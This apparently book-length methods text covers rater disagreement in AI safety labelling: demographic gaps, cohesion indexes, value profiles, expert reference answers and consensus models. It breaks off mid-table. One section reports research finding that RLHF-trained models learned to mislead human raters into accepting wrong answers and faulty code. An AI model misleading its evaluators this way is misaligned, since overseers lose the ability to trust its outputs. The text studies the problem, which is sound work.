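DICES includes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%) and 9 of the 25 White raters (36%) marked the conversation unsafe.

The permutation test used to compare guidelines also works here, if we shuffle the 48 group labels among the raters. About 2.5% of shuffles produce a gap at least this large in either direction. That would be fairly good evidence for an analyst who had predicted a gap on this conversation. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence explain the Black raters' sensitivity.

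The gap is weaker evidence for someone who found the conversation by searching through the data. The collection has 350 conversations, and even if race made no difference to any of them, as many as nine could show a gap this unlikely. Comparing more groups makes the problem worse. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05.

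The Benjamini–Hochberg correction deals with this by ranking the m p-values from smallest to largest and comparing the one in position k with a threshold of 0.05 × k/m, which is strictest for the smallest p-values. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The thresholds for those four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so only the first two results are significant.

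When the comparison covers many items, each rater's answers have to stay together during the shuffle, as in the guideline experiment.

### DICES and its multilevel models

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) designed the collection in *DICES Dataset* for comparisons like these. They had Americans rate conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited the raters from three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, aiming for equal numbers in each combination. Later analyses exclude the 19 of 123 raters whom the quality checks had flagged, leaving 104.

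Each rater answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Two raters can give the same "unsafe" rating but disagree about the harm, because one may object to a reply's politics and the other to its medical claims. An analyst looking for a clash of values should therefore also compare answers to the separate questions.

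Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with those of another 990 conversations, for a total of 252 raters in the United States and India. They analysed them with a multilevel model, which estimates differences between groups while allowing for differences between individual raters and conversations:

rating = α + α_i + γ_j + β₁X₁ + … + β_kX_k + ε

α is the overall level, α_i is the strictness of rater i, γ_j is how unsafe conversation j seems to raters generally, and ε is the remainder. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a particular group and 0 otherwise, and its β is the estimated effect of belonging to that group. The full model also lets the effect of race vary with gender, age and education.

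Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a safety problem, while East Asian women had estimated odds of doing so about 54% lower than White men's. Averaging all women together would have partly cancelled out these opposite tendencies.

Several other results are less secure. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of marking a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters, but there were only ten Indigenous raters. Among them, less education seemed to roughly triple the odds of an unsafe rating, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The paper also describes the effect of age inconsistently, linking greater age to fewer "safe" ratings in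 one place and concluding in another that younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe".

A model with terms only for individual raters and conversations accounted for 58.8% of the variation. Adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. Each rater's own term already includes whatever that rater shares with a group, so the small increase doesn't show that groups are alike. The paper separately attributes 28% of the variation to demographics and phase together. Phase was associated with the largest differences, so most of that 28% may have little to do with demographics.

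### GRASP's measures of cohesion

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a more direct way to compare agreement within and across groups. For each group, the calculation has four steps:

1. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the raters in the group. This is the within-group cohesion.
2. Do a similar calculation for pairs made up of one rater in the group and one outside it. This is the cross-group cohesion.
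3. Divide the first figure by the second to get the group association index. Above 1, members agree with one another more than with outsiders.
4. Shuffle the raters' demographic profiles to test each figure, and report which results survive the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

Suppose religious and secular raters judge 100 replies. On 80 ordinary replies, any two raters disagree 10% of the time, and half of the labels are "violation". On the other 20, which are about assisted dying, 90% of religious raters and 10% of secular raters choose "violation". Across all 100 replies, two religious raters then disagree 11.6% of the time, and a religious and a secular rater disagree 24.4% of the time. After correction for chance, cohesion is 0.76 within the religious group and 0.52 across the groups, so the index is 1.45.

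If only two of the 100 replies were about assisted dying, the index would be 1.03, although the raters would be just as divided on those two. Computing the index over a whole project can therefore hide a serious dispute about one subject, so analysts should calculate it separately for each rule.

In DICES, no age or gender group had a significant index. The table shows the combinations of race and gender with at least one significant result before correction.

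| Group | Raters | Within the group | Across groups | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Only two of these figures remain significant after the correction. One is the index for White men, a group of nine. The other is the cross-group cohesion of Latine women, who agreed with other people more than chance would predict, which hardly suggests a separate viewpoint. The evidence for both results is also a little weaker than it looks, because the published formula for the p-value counts only the shuffles on one side of the median. A group with no real difference therefore has about a 10% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

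Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the cohesion among White men to how often they chose "safe", which was nearly three times as often as "unsafe". A shared preference for one label would raise their raw agreement, but alpha corrects for how common each label is, so the preference alone can't explain a high alpha. The low index for Asian women suggests that the category combines people with different views, some of whom agree more with outsiders than with each other.

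The researchers also applied GRASP to D3, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries judged whether social media posts were offensive. Three of the eight regions had indexes above 1 that remained significant after correction: sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22). The highest index, 2.2, was for people over 50 in the region the paper calls the Sinosphere, but their cohesion was only 0.137 within the group and 0.061 across groups. Dividing by such a small number makes the index large even though agreement within the group was poor, so the index should be reported with both cohesion figures.

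### Images and larger groups

The small groups in DICES were an obvious weakness. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 23 to 25 people from each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity to build DIVE, a collection of ratings of AI-generated images. The 637 raters who passed quality checks judged 1,000 pairs of images and prompts, which the researchers had chosen partly because earlier raters had disagreed about them.

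The index was 1.12 for Black raters overall, 1.39 for those aged 18 to 27, and 1.30 for those aged 28 to 43. All three results remained significant after correction. Smaller, more specific groups can therefore be more cohesive than broad ones, as the DICES results had suggested on weaker evidence.

Rastogi and colleagues also asked each person how harmful they found the image and how harmful others would find it. The table shows how likely a rater from the first group was to give a higher score than a rater from the second, with 0.50 meaning no difference.

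| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The groups were closer when they estimated other people's reactions, so part of the difference seems to lie in raters' own reactions to the images. The differences are small, but they can change decisions about particular images. In simulations using five-rater panels and the 450 images about bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 images that panels from the rest of the pool would usually have passed.

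Large cross-national collections don't always allow this kind of comparison. PRISM records the chatbot preferences of more than a thousand people from many countries, but each person judged replies in their own conversations. Because the raters had no items in common, an analyst can't tell whether two people disagreed or just judged different replies.

### Why demographics predict individuals poorly

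A difference between groups is weak evidence of how any one member will answer. In the earlier example, where 60% of one group object and 40% of the other, someone who guesses a rater's answer from the group alone will be right 60% of the time. Group membership accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers. Assuming that each member thinks like the group's average is called the ecological fallacy, a problem Robinson identified in 1950.

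In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) examined how much demographics help predict individual labels. Using 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, they trained three versions of a model. The first learned from each rater's earlier labels, the second also had a component for each demographic group, and the third had the same components but with raters shuffled among the groups.

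The second version did no better than the others. For men, the prediction scores (on a scale to 100) were 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with the real groups and 67.6 with the shuffled ones. For women, they were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. None of the differences in the study was significant.

This is a demanding test, because the model already had each person's previous labels. If a religious rater has objected to ten replies about assisted dying, the rater's religion adds little information. The comments also covered toxicity in general, and groups may differ more over content about one of them.

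*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) addressed the first problem by also making predictions for raters the model had never seen. The study combined five collections, including DICES, with 2,614 American raters and information about their age, gender, race and education. Demographics somewhat improved predictions of new answers from raters the model had seen, and a unique code for each rater helped much more. For unseen raters, demographics made almost no difference.

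The researchers found the reason by comparing familiar raters who had common demographic profiles with those who had unique ones. Demographics helped mainly with the unique profiles. If only one rater is a woman in her forties with a particular race and education, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about women or people in their forties.

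These results weaken the case for using four demographic facts as a substitute for a person's opinions. They don't rule out real differences between groups that are too small to help predict individuals. Results also vary between studies. In Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), which the 2025 paper cites, demographics improved predictions more than rater codes did.

### Measuring values

Some evidence also supports asking raters about their values directly. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 study by Davani and colleagues in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. An analyst who has asked about values can repeat the shuffle test, grouping raters by their answers instead of by demographics.

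The questions about values need to be broader than the items. If raters' answers to "Should a chatbot help with assisted dying?" match their labels, that only shows that they gave the same opinion twice. A broader question is whether adults should control how their own lives end, and a still broader one is whether life is sacred. If answers to these predict the labels, and still do under a clarified guideline, the case for contestedness is strong.

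Many existing collections have no such questions. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model infer each person's values from some of their ratings and summarise them in a short "value profile". A second model used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers measured how much the profile reduced prediction error compared with a model given no information about the rater.

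A rater's own past answers were the most informative, followed by the profile and then, usually, demographics. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where demographics included party affiliation and were more informative than profiles. On the four largest collections, profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in the past answers.

A profile can predict someone's ratings without describing their values. A rater who thinks "offensive" includes quoting offensive language will mark many replies as violations, and the model may infer a strong dislike of offensive language. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could fit the same ratings, and that the model may choose among them arbitrarily. A profile is therefore a hypothesis that the analyst should check with the rater or against a separate questionnaire.

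### Finding groups from the ratings

An analyst can also look for groups without deciding in advance what defines them. In *Parting Crowds* (2016), Kairam and Heer clustered crowd workers who had marked entities in Wikipedia articles and tweets, and found groups that interpreted the task in different but valid ways. Averaging the workers' annotations would have hidden these groups, but the groups came from differences in how people understood the question.

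Sorensen and colleagues grouped raters by value profile. For the larger DICES collection of 990 conversations, two groups kept 60% of the useful information about individual raters and predicted ratings better than the raters' country did. When they used four groups, the groups cut across all the demographic categories. In the political survey, by contrast, the groups closely followed ideology.

The descriptions of the two DICES groups mostly concerned overall sensitivity, with "High tolerance for offensive language" in one and "Sensitivity to potential harm" in the other. The groups could have different values, or one might need less provocation before choosing "unsafe". Comparing how the groups rank the conversations would help distinguish these explanations.

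Community Notes, the programme in which users of X (formerly Twitter) add context to posts, uses a model that separates strictness from viewpoint. Other users rate whether a note is helpful, and the model predicts each rating as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous user u is, and i_n is how helpful note n seems after allowing for viewpoint. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n can be positive or negative. A user is likely to rate a note higher when the two factors have the same sign and lower when their signs differ. The model estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right.

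The same equation can describe ratings of chatbot replies, where 1 means acceptable and 0 means unacceptable. In this example, the average rating is 0.5, and two equally generous raters have viewpoint factors of +1 and −1.

| Reply | i_n | f_n | Prediction for the first rater | Prediction for the second rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | 0.45 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Assisted dying | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
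| Threat to the user | −0.45 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Community Notes looks for notes with a high i_n, because these have support that a shared viewpoint doesn't explain. An analyst looking for contested items would look for an f_n far from zero. With only one factor, the model captures the largest division in the data and leaves smaller ones in the residual. If politics divides raters on most replies and religion on only a few, the dispute over assisted dying may not show up in f_n.

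These methods can also find groups in random data, because some raters will agree unusually often by chance. The analyst should form the groups from half the items and test them on the other half. If members still agree with one another more than with outsiders, the division is probably real. The analyst can then look at the items that separate the groups and ask a few raters from each side what they understood the rule to mean, which may show whether the division concerns values.

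### When no gap appears

Suppose 60% of older raters and 60% of younger raters approve of the reply on assisted dying. Two raters picked at random will disagree 48% of the time whether or not they are in the same age group, so comparing age groups shows no difference. But all the raters who object could be religious and all those who approve secular. If the project recorded only age, this complete division over values would look like random noise.

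Repeat ratings help tell the two apart. If raters disagree with themselves much less often than with each other, the analyst should look for other values or hidden groups.

Raters do not always divide into clear groups by their values. Sorensen and colleagues' groups preserved much less of the useful information for a collection of hate-speech ratings than for DICES, and the same was true for a collection of moral judgements based on thousands of distinct values. The grouping method may have failed on these two collections, or people's values may differ in too many ways for a few groups to describe.

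A study may also have too few raters in each group. For the 60% and 40% in the earlier example, a comparison on one item needs about 190 raters per group to bring the standard error of the gap down to 5 points. Pooling items that raise the same moral question can't fully make up for having few raters, because 12 people still give little information about the rest of their group.

### Other reasons for a gap

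Groups can also differ because their members understand an item differently. A greeting that is friendly in one dialect may sound like an insult to someone who doesn't speak it. Orlikowski and colleagues cite Sap and colleagues (2019), who found that White raters were on average more likely to label African-American English as toxic. Such a gap might reflect prejudice, unfamiliar usage or both. Briefly explaining the phrase to a random half of the raters would show how much of the gap depends on understanding it.

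Knowledge of a subject can have the same effect. A rater who has never heard of lynching may see nothing wrong with the chatbot's reply about the tree. DICES asked raters whether they were familiar with each conversation's topic, and DIVE let raters answer "unsure" if they lacked the cultural background. An analyst can compare the groups again using only raters who say they know the subject, though people don't always realise what they have missed. The comparison is harder when the missing knowledge is specialised, because experts may differ from other raters in their values as well as their knowledge.

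Groups, like individual raters, may differ in strictness while ranking the replies in the same order. Strictness can depend on values, since someone who cares more about preventing harm may deliberately choose a lower threshold. Adding examples of each grade to the scale, without using any of the disputed replies, would help show whether the raters meant different things by the numbers.

Finally, a project may recruit its groups in different ways. In the data that Homan and colleagues analysed, the first two phases included raters in India and the United States, while the third used only Americans and had more unsafe conversations. Between the first and third phases, South Asian raters' tendency to mark conversations unsafe rose much more than White raters' did. Because the conversations, the raters and where many of them lived had all changed, the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

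## Testing for unverifiability with experts and known answers

A gap between groups can also appear because one group is able to check an answer and the other isn't. Pharmacists and lay raters who differ over whether two medicines are safe together may have the same values and read the guideline the same way. To test for unverifiability, an analyst gives raters better means of checking and sees whether they converge on the correct answer. The test has five steps:

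1. Choose items that have a correct answer, including some on which the first panel agreed.
2. Get an independent reference answer for each item.
3. Have several groups of raters judge the same items, with more time, better tools or more expertise in each successive group.
4. Calculate disagreement within each group.
5. Score each group against the reference answers.

The analyst can randomly assign time and tools to raters, but not expertise. If lay raters who are given a database of drug interactions do better than those who aren't, the database is the likely reason. A gap between pharmacists and lay raters has more possible explanations, because the two groups also differ in education and perhaps in how cautious they are.

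The table shows invented results for 40 replies that wrongly say two medicines are safe to take together. For simplicity, the share of each group that accepts a reply is the same for all 40 replies.

| Raters | Accept the wrong reply | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lay, three minutes | 80% | 0.32 |
| Lay, 30 minutes and a search engine | 50% | 0.50 |
| Lay, with the drug database | 15% | 0.26 |
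| Pharmacists, with the drug database | 5% | 0.10 |

Extra time raised both accuracy and disagreement, as naming the unclear cases apparently did in the dog-labelling task.

Close agreement among experts can mislead too. For most of the twentieth century, doctors largely believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found that a bacterium caused most of them. A panel of specialists in 1975 would have agreed closely on the wrong cause, since they had learned it from the same textbooks. Lower disagreement among experts is therefore a sign that they think alike, and we can tell whether they are right only by checking their judgements against the reference answers.

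### Where reference answers come from

| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer checks every step of a theorem | The formal statement may differ from the written one |
| Execution | A program runs on a set of tests | The tests may miss a fault |
| Measurement | A laboratory analyses a blood sample | The measurement may be inaccurate |
| Later events | A forecast comes true or doesn't | A sound forecast can fail by chance |
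| Expert panel | Specialists agree on a diagnosis | They may share a mistake |

An expert panel is the weakest of these sources, but for many items it is the only one available. Its members shouldn't see a model's verdict before they answer. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), ten people assessed each of 30 chatbot scenarios after reading an AI judge's verdict and reasoning. The majority agreed with the AI judge in every scenario. The paper acknowledges that the reasoning probably influenced them, so their agreement shows that people found the verdicts acceptable but isn't an independent check.

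*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) was an early large comparison of raters with different expertise. Specialists wrote difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Other people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the same field chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. People with similar qualifications in other fields chose it 34% of the time, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour on each question on average. Guessing would have given 25%, so time and web access did little to make up for their lack of expertise.

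The project paid writers bonuses for questions that experts got right and outsiders got wrong, so the gap between the two groups is wider than it would be for ordinary questions. The writers also supplied the reference answers. The paper reports that expert accuracy rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes the experts recognised in retrospect, but by then they had seen the writer's explanation. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored specialists on the hardest part of the set, so projects can no longer assume that expert raters know more than the model they are judging.

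### When raters agree on a wrong answer

Raters who can't check an answer may still agree on it, because the same things mislead them. Before the main experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 90 students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. The researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong. On one question, only 19% of the students were right. Two students picked at random would disagree on it only 31% of the time. A panel of ten would have a wrong majority about 97% of the time, and adding raters would make a wrong majority even more likely.

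Training can make this problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve. In one task, 35 raters had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the other, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own tests.

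The table shows how often raters accepted wrong outputs. The last column gives the pairwise disagreement that these rates would produce if every wrong output were equally convincing.

| Task and source of the reward | Accepted before training | Accepted after | Implied disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 48% → 45% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 50% → 42% |
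| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 42% → 50% |

In all three cases raters became much worse at spotting errors, but disagreement would have fallen in two and risen in the third, so nobody could have detected the decline from disagreement alone.

The raters were still trying. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote a few more tests for them, but wrong programs often passed all of the raters' tests. The reference answers came from a larger set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, that people had designed without a time limit.

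Another comparison in the study shows that the raters shared mistakes. On the programming task, their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the correct answers. If the raters' verdicts agreed only because they tracked the correct answers, each rater would correlate with those answers at about √0.63, or 0.79. This is higher than 0.63 because the correct answers, unlike another rater's verdicts, contain no random errors. The shortfall suggests that the same features of the programs misled several people.

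Wen and colleagues didn't vary the raters' expertise, so the study can't show how much raters would have gained from more programming skill. They also used small models that are now old. The reading task gives a hint about whether more time would help, since its reference answers came from people who read without a time limit. However, those people hadn't read the model's arguments for the wrong answer.

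Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered questions, discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each, and could then change their answers. The researchers told some chatbots always to argue for the correct answer at first and others always to argue for the wrong one. When participants saw the right answer after each discussion, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the unreliable chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, but this difference was not dependable.

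A project could give raters some practice items and then reveal the answers. This would teach them how far to trust a particular model, but it wouldn't help them check a new claim about medicines. If they learned that the model was usually right, they would probably agree more often in accepting its remaining errors.

### A partly checked collection of proofs

Mathematicians largely share a standard for what counts as a proof, and their values have little bearing on whether a proof is valid, so when they can't tell whether one works, vagueness and contestedness are unlikely explanations. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model, covering 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores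 y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and affected the two related to it. Three papers that rely on the same step don't support one another, just as three raters who consult the same faulty web page provide only one piece of evidence. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found it in an internal audit.

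Even specialists have had trouble with the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found a solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal check. If the best available experts can't follow an argument, adding more experts won't help much, and a formal proof may be the only practical reference.

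Even after a computer has checked a formal proof, a person still has to compare it with the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports on a study of OpenAI's earlier proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the computer-checked version, written in Lean, didn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one.

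The formally checked results are also an unreliable basis for estimating the error rate of the whole release. If the model tried to formalise everything and failed most often where the argument was wrong, errors would be concentrated in the unchecked results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. To estimate how many do, specialists would have to check a random sample of the unchecked results.

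### What expert review can settle

Experts resolved many of their differences over retinal photographs. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) had three retina specialists grade photographs separately for diabetic eye disease, then discuss their differences until they agreed. Where the majority vote had differed from the final grade, the most common reasons were missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels; 36%), marks that were not part of the eye (20%) and misclassified bleeding (16%).

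These were mistakes of perception. When a colleague points out a microaneurysm that a specialist overlooked, the specialist can check the photograph to see whether the colleague is right. The final grade is therefore better evidence than a majority vote, although specialists can also agree on a wrong answer after discussion, and a second examination of the patient's eye would be more independent.

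Experts' factual labels may need checking too. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who verified claims in AI-written news reached an alpha of only 0.39. Fact-checkers then reviewed over 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The 60% figure excludes claims on which the experts and the AI judge agreed, and it combines expert errors with claims that had no clear answer.

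Expertise did much less to bring raters into agreement on mental health replies in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists graded 360 chatbot replies on eight criteria after a 90-minute session practising with the rubric and discussing their differences. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical grades and near 0 when their grades have little in common, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

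Agreement was worst on whether a reply set proper boundaries, with an alpha of −0.203. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, C said that a high grade required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

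The paper argues that more discussion would only force one of the raters to give up a clinical principle. That is plausible, but the evidence has other explanations. A and C applied different tests for the same grade, which a gap in the rubric would also produce. The negative alpha mostly reflects a difference in strictness, because A's grades for boundaries averaged 3.8 and C's averaged 2.1. It doesn't show that they ranked the replies in opposite orders, and C's grades hardly varied, so they barely rank the replies.

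To separate these explanations, researchers could replace the single grade with two questions, asking whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether such a reply should say so. The psychiatrists would probably agree on the first question. If they still disagreed on the second, that would be much stronger evidence that the judgement is contested.

Other grades in the study couldn't be verified. The psychiatrists estimated how likely a reply was to cause harm, which could in principle be tested against what happened to real users. But the researchers had invented the users, so there were no outcomes to observe. One psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response". The psychiatrists also lacked context, so each had to imagine who was receiving the reply and might have pictured a different person. Nobody graded a reply twice, so the study also can't rule out that individual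 psychiatrists graded inconsistently.

HealthBench offers little help in deciding how far medical expertise reduces disagreement, since its weak test of physicians' specialties found no significant effect.

### Experts who agree because they apply the same policy

An expert in AI safety is often someone trained in a company's rules, so agreement among experts may show only that the training worked. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) compared five policy-trained raters per image with a pool of about 630 people in 30 demographic groups like DIVE's. For about 25% of the images, most of the trained raters chose "safe" but the larger pool chose "unsafe". The gap was widest for images that might show bias.

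Groups in the larger pool differed even on images where all the trained raters agreed. On images that every trained rater called unsafe, young Black women gave scores that roughly matched that verdict, while young East Asian men gave lower scores. On images that every trained rater called safe, young White men mostly agreed, but South Asian women aged 44 or over saw harm in many of them.

Rastogi and colleagues chose these groups to illustrate the range and reported no significance test for them. Each group had about 20 people who each judged 50 of the 1,000 images, so a group's score for an image usually came from a single person. Some of the variation between groups is therefore due to differences between individuals.

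The two sets of raters also answered different questions. The trained raters decided whether an image was safe under a policy, while the larger pool said how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought other people would find it. Someone can correctly say that a picture of a stereotypical secretary is within the policy and still find it harmful. Comparing the answers can reveal a gap between the policy and public opinion, but it can't show that either set of raters was mistaken, because there is no independent reference answer for how harmful an image is.

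### Cultural consensus theory

Sometimes an analyst has no reference answers and doesn't know which raters are the experts. Anthropologists have the same problem when they study what a community believes. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate each person's knowledge from the pattern of agreement. The theory assumes that everyone answers from one shared answer key, that people answer independently once the key is fixed, and that each person knows about as much on one question as on another.

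Suppose rater i knows a share D_i of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest. Two raters match when both know the answer, or otherwise by luck half the time. If m_ij is the share of questions on which raters i and j match, then

2m_ij − 1 = D_i D_j

The left side is the match rate after correction for guessing. Three raters provide three such equations, which is enough to find the three unknowns. If the first and second match on 86% of questions, the first and third on 77%, and the second and third on 74%, the corrected rates are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The first rater's knowledge is then

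D₁ = √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9

The same calculation, which doesn't use the answer key, gives 0.8 for the second rater and 0.6 for the third. The first rater knows 90% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, so 95% of that rater's answers should match the key.

With more raters, a factor analysis finds the D values that best reproduce the whole table of corrected match rates. It also yields eigenvalues, which measure how much of the table each factor accounts for. By the usual rule, there is a single answer key if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second and no rater has a negative D. A large second eigenvalue suggests that some raters are using a different answer key.

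In one example, Romney, Weller and Batchelder asked women in urban Guatemala which diseases were contagious and which needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, a traditional distinction. Only the responses about contagion fitted a single answer key.

The rule can fail on contested items. Suppose ten raters form two camps of five, and each rater has a D of 0.9 for their own camp's key. The table shows what happens as the two keys diverge, ignoring chance variation.

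| Items on which the keys agree | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.10 | 0 | unlimited |
| 80% | 6.48 | 1.62 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.05 | 4.05 | 1 |
| 0% | 8.10 | 0 | unlimited |

In the second row, the camps give opposite answers on a fifth of the items, but the ratio still passes the test. With equal camps like these, the rule misses any dispute that affects less than a quarter of the items. If 20 of 100 replies are about assisted dying, the analyst has to examine those 20 separately.

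The last row shows what a separate analysis might produce if the camps disagreed about all of those replies. The eigenvalues are the same as for perfect consensus, because one factor can describe two exactly opposite keys. The dispute shows only in the signs, which are positive for five raters and negative for five, so the analyst has to check the signs as well as the ratio.

The theory also can't show whether the raters' shared answer key is correct. This doesn't matter to an anthropologist studying what people believe about contagion. But if ten lay raters all trust confident replies about medicines, their ratings will fit one factor and they will appear highly knowledgeable, whether or not those replies are right. A second factor doesn't prove that the raters hold different values, because half of them may have used a faulty website or interpreted an unclear rule differently.

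Even a small set of reference answers helps detect errors that raters share. If the theory estimates that raters are right 95% of the time but they match the reference on only 60% of items, they must be agreeing on something other than the truth. This comparison is fair only if the items with reference answers are typical of the rest.

### Dawid and Skene's model

Projects that combine ratings into a single label more often use the model from Dawid and Skene (1979), who illustrated it with anaesthetists' judgements of whether patients were fit for an anaesthetic. The model assumes that each item has one true label and that each rater has a characteristic pattern of errors. For instance, it can represent a rater who misses many violations but rarely raises a false alarm, which the simpler version of cultural consensus theory can't.

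The method starts with a rough guess at the true labels, often the majority vote. It uses them to estimate how often each rater gives each label when another is correct, then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results settle. If p_j is the overall share of items with true label j, and π_i(j, l) is the probability that rater i gives label l when the truth is j, then

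P(truth is j, given the labels) ∝ p_j × π₁(j, l₁) × π₂(j, l₂) × …

where l₁, l₂ and so on are the labels that the raters gave. Suppose "correct" and "incorrect" are equally common and three raters are each right 80% of the time. If all three mark a reply correct, the probability that it is correct is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%.

The multiplication is valid only if the raters' errors are independent. If all three took their answer from the same website, and that site is right 80% of the time, the probability that their answer is right is still 80%, but the model would give 98.5%. Cultural consensus theory has the same weakness, but it checks whether one answer key fits the raters. The model lacks that check, so it can treat sincere moral objections as errors.

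An analyst who has reference answers for some items can enter them as fixed truths and estimate the raters' error rates partly from those items. This protects against shared mistakes if the raters also make the same kind of mistake on the reference items. It doesn't help with moral questions, because nobody can supply reference answers for them.

### When expertise coincides with values

Suppose hospice doctors object to assisted dying more often than the public does. If they also reject a reply about it more often, the analyst can't tell whether they spotted an error or rejected the reply because they oppose assisted dying. The comparison needs supporters and opponents among both the experts and the lay raters.

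It also needs a question of fact. In this invented example, a reply claims that most patients who request assisted dying in a certain country do not give pain as a reason, and official records confirm this.

| Raters | Supporters who call it correct | Objectors who call it correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | 60% | 40% |
| Doctors, if knowledge settles the matter | 92% | 88% |
| Doctors, if values affect how they read the evidence | 90% | 45% |

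In the last row, doctors are more accurate than lay raters overall, but their expertise has also widened the gap between supporters and objectors from 20 points to 45.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) reported a similar pattern in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave 1,111 Americans the results of a fictional experiment and asked what the numbers showed. One version of the experiment was about a skin cream.

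| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
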